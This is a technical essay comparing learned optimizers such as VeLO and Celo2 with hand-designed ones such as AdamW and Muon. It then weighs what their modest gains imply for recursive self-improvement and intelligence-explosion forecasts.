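AdamW updates each weight independently, so software can divide the weights among chips in any way. Muon, SOAP and Celo2's orthogonalization are harder to split because they need whole matrices. Khona and colleagues had to write a new system that assigns complete layers to each chip and sends the updated weights while the next step is under way.

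Longer steps also reduce the benefit. A 1.1x speedup in steps disappears if each step takes 10% longer. But this overhead doesn't explain why gains shrink on larger models, because Wen and colleagues found the decline when measuring tokens, not seconds. Relative overhead also often falls in large runs, since the optimizer runs once per batch however many tokens the batch contains.

AlgoPerf, the MLCommons benchmark from which VeLO's developers had borrowed tasks, measures the time to reach a target score on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which had 18 entries and eight main tasks. A version of Shampoo won the category in which entrants could try five combinations of settings per task, and it trained the networks about 28% faster on average than NAdamW. Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the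 learning-rate schedule with an average of the weights over time, won the category without such tuning and was about 8% faster on average than the baseline. Both averages are approximate because they count a failed run as if it had succeeded just after the time limit.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round's results for the category without tuning. The round had nine tasks, including a language model, and each of the 13 entries had to use the same settings for every task, apart from the batch size. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, ahead of an entry whose settings made it practically identical to AdamW. Muon came sixth. It narrowly missed several targets and would have come first if the targets had been 12% easier. Lion, the only entry found by machine search, is eleventh in the paper's list, which matches the ranking wherever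 the text states an entry's place.

Scores in this category depend more on reliability across very different networks than on speed on any one of them, so they have little bearing on a company that can tune for a single large model. The category does test VeLO's original goal of training without tuning, and the best entries so far are variants of AdamW.

### The limits of averaged gradients

In a large training run, each chip computes gradients on its share of the batch, and the software averages them before the optimizer takes a step. The optimizer therefore receives one gradient value per weight, even when the batch contains millions of tokens.

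The average gradient over a batch doesn't show how much the examples differ. Suppose two weights both have an average gradient of 0.01. Every example gives 0.01 for the first weight, while for the second, half the examples give 1.01 and half give −0.99. A large step is much safer for the first weight, but the optimizer can't distinguish the two from a single batch's average. It can only compare averages from successive batches, as AdamW does with its running average of squared gradients.

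If most of the useful information is gone before the optimizer acts, any update rule, whether designed by a person or a machine, can have only a limited advantage over AdamW. No experiment has established such a limit, but some results are consistent with it. Wen and colleagues found speed-ups of about 1.3 times for all the matrix-based optimizers they tested on models of up to 0.5 billion weights, even though the optimizers use quite different formulas. Qiu and colleagues found speed-ups of about 1.4 times for each of Muon, SOAP and Shampoo.

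Other evidence suggests that the limit, if there is one, lies well above AdamW. Muon receives the same gradients as AdamW and makes better use of them. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* also tests a variant called MuonMD and reports that AdamW needed 2.01 times as much compute as this variant.

Giving an optimizer more information doesn't guarantee a better result. Sophia, a hand-designed optimizer, estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient, but Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up over AdamW on models with fewer than 0.5 billion weights. VeLO also took the training loss and the progress of the run as inputs, but still failed on large models. DiscoRL is less affected by this limit because, unlike an ordinary optimizer, it sets the targets used to compute the gradients.

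### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Wolpert and Macready proved that no search method outperforms the others on average over all problems, and a small example shows why. Suppose a method has three settings to choose from, and each has a loss of either 0 or 1. There are then eight possible problems. Whichever setting the method tries first, it finds a 0 in four of them. Its second try finds a 0 in two more and its third in one more, and the last problem has no 0. Every order of trying the settings gives the same counts, even if the method uses earlier results to decide what to try next.

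The theorem extends this to any finite set of settings and losses, provided that the method never tries the same setting twice and that all problems are equally likely. Almost all of these problems are pure noise, so the loss at one point gives no information about the loss nearby. But the losses of real networks are regular enough for gradients to point towards better weights, which is why gradient descent works.

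The theorems therefore don't rule out an optimizer that beats AdamW on every network people want to train, and they don't imply that a learned optimizer's advantage will shrink as models grow. They apply equally to hand-designed optimizers, so they give no reason to prefer those. Experiments are needed to find out whether small image classifiers and large language models have enough regularities in common for a learned optimizer to transfer, and Celo2's results suggest that they share quite a lot.

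### Rivals that keep improving

VeLO's weights have not changed since 2022, while competing optimizers have improved. Muon appeared in 2024, and Khona and colleagues list ten recent variants of it. FOAM matches SOAP while storing half as much data, and both beat Muon and AdamW on a model with 1.56 billion weights.

This explains Celo2's position better than the other causes. Celo2 beat AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, which would have been remarkable in 2022, but by 2026 it also had to beat Muon. Machine search can benefit from human progress too. Celo2 uses Muon's orthogonalization, and the search by Mroueh and colleagues started from Muon, but each borrowed part also raises the standard the learned part has to exceed.

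Developers of leading language models have so far chosen hand-designed optimizers wherever the choice is public. In *Adam symmetry theorem*, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026) looked up the optimizers used to train many prominent models, including the 28 that scored highest on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Several major developers don't disclose their optimizers, but every disclosed one was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. The models trained with Muon also used AdamW for some of their weights. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, was one of the first very large models to use a form of Muon.

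AdamW is the most widely used optimizer, but there is room for a better one. Dereich and colleagues prove that on a class of simple quadratic problems, Adam settles at the wrong point unless the data are symmetrically distributed. This happens because a large gradient also increases the number by which Adam divides it. If rare large gradients in one direction should balance frequent small ones in the other, Adam shrinks the large ones too much. The error is usually small in practice, and it falls with larger batches and with $\beta_2$ closer to 1.

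### Repaying the cost of a search

Even an optimizer that works on large models has to save more compute than the search for it used. Suppose that training with the best existing optimizer would take an amount of compute $B$. With a speed-up $s$ it takes $B/s$, which saves a fraction $1-1/s$. A search that cost $K$ has paid for itself when

$$B = \frac{K}{1 - 1/s}$$

The table gives this amount for three searches, taking VeLO's cost as 4,000 TPU-months and Lion's as 100.

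| Speed-up | Compute saved | VeLO | Lion | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 44,000 TPU-months | 1,100 TPU-months | 50 GPU-hours |
| 1.4 | 29% | 14,000 TPU-months | 350 TPU-months | 16 GPU-hours |
| 4 | 75% | 5,300 TPU-months | 130 TPU-months | 6 GPU-hours |

Ignoring differences between chips, 44,000 TPU-months is about seven months on the 6,144 chips used for PaLM. A large company could therefore recover the compute used to train VeLO even with a speed-up of 1.1, if VeLO achieved that on large models. VeLO achieved a speed-up of about 4 only on small networks, where there is little compute to save. Each task in its main benchmark takes less than an hour on one chip, so 5,300 TPU-months is enough for almost four million runs.

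The speed-up in the formula has to account for the time per step. If an optimizer reduces the number of steps by a factor of 1.1 but each step takes 5% longer, the speed-up is only 1.048, and VeLO's break-even point doubles to 88,000 TPU-months. The baseline also has to be the best optimizer available. Anyone can use Muon without running a search, so a learned optimizer that is 1.4 times as fast as AdamW saves nothing if Muon is equally fast.

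Celo2's meta-training takes only 4.5 GPU-hours, so the compute needed for the search is no longer an obstacle. A single modest training run would save at least that much, but only if Celo2 beat the alternatives. At 1.3 billion weights, Celo2 with ELO lost to Muon, and an optimizer with a speed-up below 1 saves no compute, however long the training run.

Celo2's meta-training takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it with other tasks and designs, which was not feasible for VeLO. Testing the resulting optimizers now takes more compute than meta-training them. Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, or $2 \times 10^{20}$ for 1.3 billion weights and the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. That is roughly 140 hours on an H100 GPU at typical efficiency, about 30 times as long as Celo2's meta-training. A fair comparison needs several such runs for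 each optimizer.

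## What the record says about recursive gains from search

More than thirty years of searching for better learning algorithms have brought only modest gains on large models. Nobody has shown that a machine-found optimizer made the next search much more productive. A sceptic can infer that such searches are unlikely to set off runaway improvement on their own.

This inference applies to searches for learning algorithms, not to AI research as a whole. It is also only a judgement of probability, because researchers have rarely run a second round, so the record contains good evidence about the size of first gains but very little about whether gains compound.

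The online essay *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* comes close to the sceptical argument. It says that attempts to search for network architectures and to learn better optimizers had not been "super successful", and that no automatically designed method was in widespread use. (Google's use of Lion for search advertisements is a partial exception.) But the essay treats this as the area where least is known, and relies more on scaling laws, under which each further step in performance takes ever more data and compute.

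A comment on another essay, *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, puts the inference in terms of probability. Fast takeoff theories allow for either steady growth up to now or an explosion, while slow takeoff theories predict only steady growth, so observing steady growth is evidence against fast takeoff.

The argument is valid, but its strength depends on how soon an explosion should happen if the fast theory is true. Suppose someone starts with even odds on the fast theory and thinks that, if it is true, there was an 80% chance of no explosion by now. Seeing none should lower their confidence in the theory from 50% to 44%. Many people who expect a fast takeoff think it will begin only once AI systems can do most AI research, so for them the record so far is weak evidence.

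### Arguments for high returns

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, expects learning algorithms to go from hand-designed to learned, as image features did. The researchers who revived learned optimizers cited the same precedent. Clune adds that by 2019 automated searches had found some of the best image-network architectures. He proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together, and he lists optimizers such as Adam among the parts it could replace.

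Clune also argues that the approach has already worked once, since Darwinian evolution, a simple search, produced human brains, which learn very well. He concedes that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that learning to learn takes a lot of compute too. His prediction has no date, so modest results so far can't refute it. Among the systems described here, DiscoRL is the best evidence for his prediction because it improved with more environments and compute.

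In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much an AI system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates the question with a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to $k$ new ones. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, $k$ was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

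He uses logarithms to set out the sceptical case, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". If an amount of work $w$ yields an improvement of $\log w$, and the system reinvests it, the total improvement becomes $\log(w + \log w)$, and so on. For $w = 1{,}000$ and natural logarithms, the sequence is 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

Yudkowsky's case for high returns also starts from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the one before it, so gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more selection. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI system could. He calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison also concerns whole minds, including their hardware, so it offers little guidance on how far an optimizer can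 improve.

Eth and Davidson use more recent data in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research with a fixed amount of computing hardware. Better software would then mean more or better researchers, but each further improvement would be harder to find. Software efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of human researchers working on it, which they use to measure research effort. In their model, this means progress would accelerate.

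### A model of repeated improvement

A simple model shows when gains from search would compound. Let $s$ be the speed of the current improver relative to the one that people started with, and $C$ the compute for each search relative to a reference search. The speed of the next improver is

$$s' = (Cs)^p$$

Doubling the improver's speed has the same effect here as doubling the compute. The exponent $p$ determines how much additional search pays off. With $p = 0.5$, for example, four times as much search produces an improver that is twice as fast. If $p$ is below 1, repeated rounds bring the speed closer and closer to

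$$s^* = C^{p/(1-p)}$$

In the table, $s$ starts at 1 and every search uses ten times the reference compute. The values of $p$ are illustrative because nobody has measured $p$.

| $p$ | After one round | After two | After three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 28 | 90 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.2 | 16 | 440 | 23,000 | none |

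At $p = 1$, every round multiplies the speed by ten, and above 1 the multiplier grows each round. But a process that levels off can still speed up a great deal first, as the row for 0.8 shows.

Growing compute can produce gains that look like compounding but do not sustain themselves. If a company multiplied $C$ by ten before every round, the improver would keep getting faster even at $p = 0.2$, eventually by a factor of about 1.8 per round. These gains would fade soon after the compute stopped growing.

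Treating $p$ as constant is also a simplification. A learned optimizer with a fixed architecture and fixed tasks can't get below a certain meta-loss, so $p$ must fall towards zero as the optimizer approaches that limit.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar condition for AI research as a whole. In the simplest version, the efficiency of algorithms, $A$, grows at the rate

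$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as $A$ rises, a pattern called self-sustaining acceleration. When it is below 1, $A$ keeps growing but the percentage rate falls. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for example, $A$ eventually grows with the square of time. The search model settles because each round starts over, whereas in this model each improvement adds to the ones before. Real searches fall somewhere in between, since the Lion search began with AdamW and Celo2 borrowed from Muon.

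### Experiments that would measure the exponent

Researchers could estimate $p$ by running the same search with 1, 10 and 100 times as much compute, several times each, and testing the winners on tasks of realistic size. The slope of speed against compute, with both on logarithmic scales, is $p$. If ten times the compute raised the speed from 1.20 to 1.30, $p$ would be about 0.035. At $C = 10$, all rounds after the first would then together add only about 0.3%.

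A second experiment would keep the compute fixed and use the winner to run the next search. If the winner is twice as fast as the original improver, it should help as much as doubling the compute would. If it helps less, the feedback is weaker than the model predicts. The experiments in which learned optimizers trained other learned optimizers did not include this comparison.

Comparing past projects is not a reliable way to estimate $p$. VeLO used roughly 600,000 times as many chip-hours as Celo2, but Celo2 works better on large language models because people improved the design in between. An estimate that ignored those improvements would make $p$ negative.

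### The optimizer's share of past progress

If optimizers have contributed only a small part of past progress, a low ceiling for them is weak evidence about the rest of AI research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why language models needed so much less compute in 2023 than in 2012. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Choosing a better optimizer was among the more useful changes but reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Adam's advantage over SGD seemed to be the same at every model size they tested.

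Changing the architecture had a much larger effect, which grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gains to the compute budgets of 2023:

| Change | Estimated reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
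| Changes that help equally at all scales | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. On that measure, the first two rows account for 88% of the total.

The exact figures are uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. The study also ends before Muon appeared. It may understate the value of Adam, because Adam also makes it practical to spread a run over many chips. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train a larger transformer using SGD with batches of more than 128.

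Other researchers attribute most of the progress to data. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that newer models do well on benchmarks largely because they were trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Llama 2, an older model trained mostly on random web pages, would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better, but benchmarks don't test for that. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared changes in training text since 2019 with changes to models and optimizers. They found that data contributed more, though they warn against concluding that the work on models mattered much less.

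Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) cautions that changing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could shift them by nearly a factor of ten. Still, none of these accounts treats optimizers as a main driver of progress. The sceptical inference is therefore much weaker for AI research in general than for optimizers.

### Tests at full scale

Better architectures may be just as hard for a search to find as better optimizers. Results on small proxy tasks tend to overstate the benefit of new optimizers, which often shrinks on larger models, but they can understate the benefit of an architecture whose advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a useful change might even make small models worse. Researchers would have to train larger models to recognize such a change.

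Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient, so tests could speed up as research does. This works for many experiments but less well for optimizers, because testing a new optimizer requires running it, and a faster existing optimizer doesn't shorten that run.

It is not known how much automated researchers could achieve with little compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Automated researchers with more ideas would therefore be competing for compute that people already use heavily.

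### In-context learning

In-context learning, which every large language model can do, is the best counterexample to general pessimism about learned learning algorithms. If a prompt defines a few invented words and asks for a translation of a sentence that contains them, the model learns the words from the prompt while its weights stay the same. The procedure it follows emerged in training, without anyone writing it, because picking up patterns from earlier text makes a model better at predicting what comes next.

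Clune described the same principle for recurrent networks. An outer loop sets the weights, and the network then learns through changes in its internal signals. A recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, so it could represent any learning algorithm, including ones better than those people have designed. On simple reinforcement-learning tasks, such networks learned when to explore and when to use what they had already learned.

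In-context learning works in the largest models, which learned optimizers have struggled to train. Like DiscoRL, it developed on tasks close to those it is used for rather than on small proxies. So machines can find learning algorithms that are useful at scale.

In-context learning is weaker evidence for recursive improvement, because it depends on weights trained by a hand-designed optimizer such as AdamW and doesn't replace that optimizer when a company trains the next model. It can help indirectly, since a language model working as a researcher needs it to make sense of unfamiliar code and results.

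### Searches that start with knowledge

Newer searches use language models trained on the research literature, whereas AutoML-Zero relied on random mutations. The inefficiency of random mutation is therefore a poor predictor of what newer searches can do.

The results so far, however, have mostly been variations on known optimizers, and returns seem to fall quickly. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Two of the most active contributors told METR how long their work had taken, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,500. Much of that time went into ideas that failed.

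METR then let six AI models work on the already optimized code, each with a budget of up to $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that the AI agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars. Returns on people's work fell much more slowly.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. In the search model, this means $p$ falls towards zero as $C$ grows. But a more capable AI model may find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, so a plateau for one generation doesn't set the limit for the next.

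### Estimates for the whole research loop

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available data into a rough estimate of how strongly AI systems now speed up their own development. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, which includes both researchers and compute for experiments. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1. $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort when the index rises by one point. The last factor is the number of points the index rises when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5. Acceleration would therefore sustain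 itself if each point made research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the current value, the researchers used the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which gives

$$u \approx \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or 9% per point, a little over half of what is needed. Even this is probably too high. People tend to overestimate such gains, and their own work is only one input to research. In METR's survey of technical workers, the reported gains were between 1.4 and 2 times, and a doubling would correspond to only about 4% per point.

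The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted, not just the first. Using that estimate in the formula lowers the threshold from their 9% to about 7%. Two of the researchers, writing in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

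The feedback also appears to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

Acceleration could begin and then stall. If AI systems improve only some parts of training, the remaining parts limit the total gain, as with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also think AI progress might accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimizing code, well before it does on broader work.

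Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

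Better measurements could narrow this disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI models for research. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would show directly how well one can replace the other. Since this would be expensive, they propose a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.
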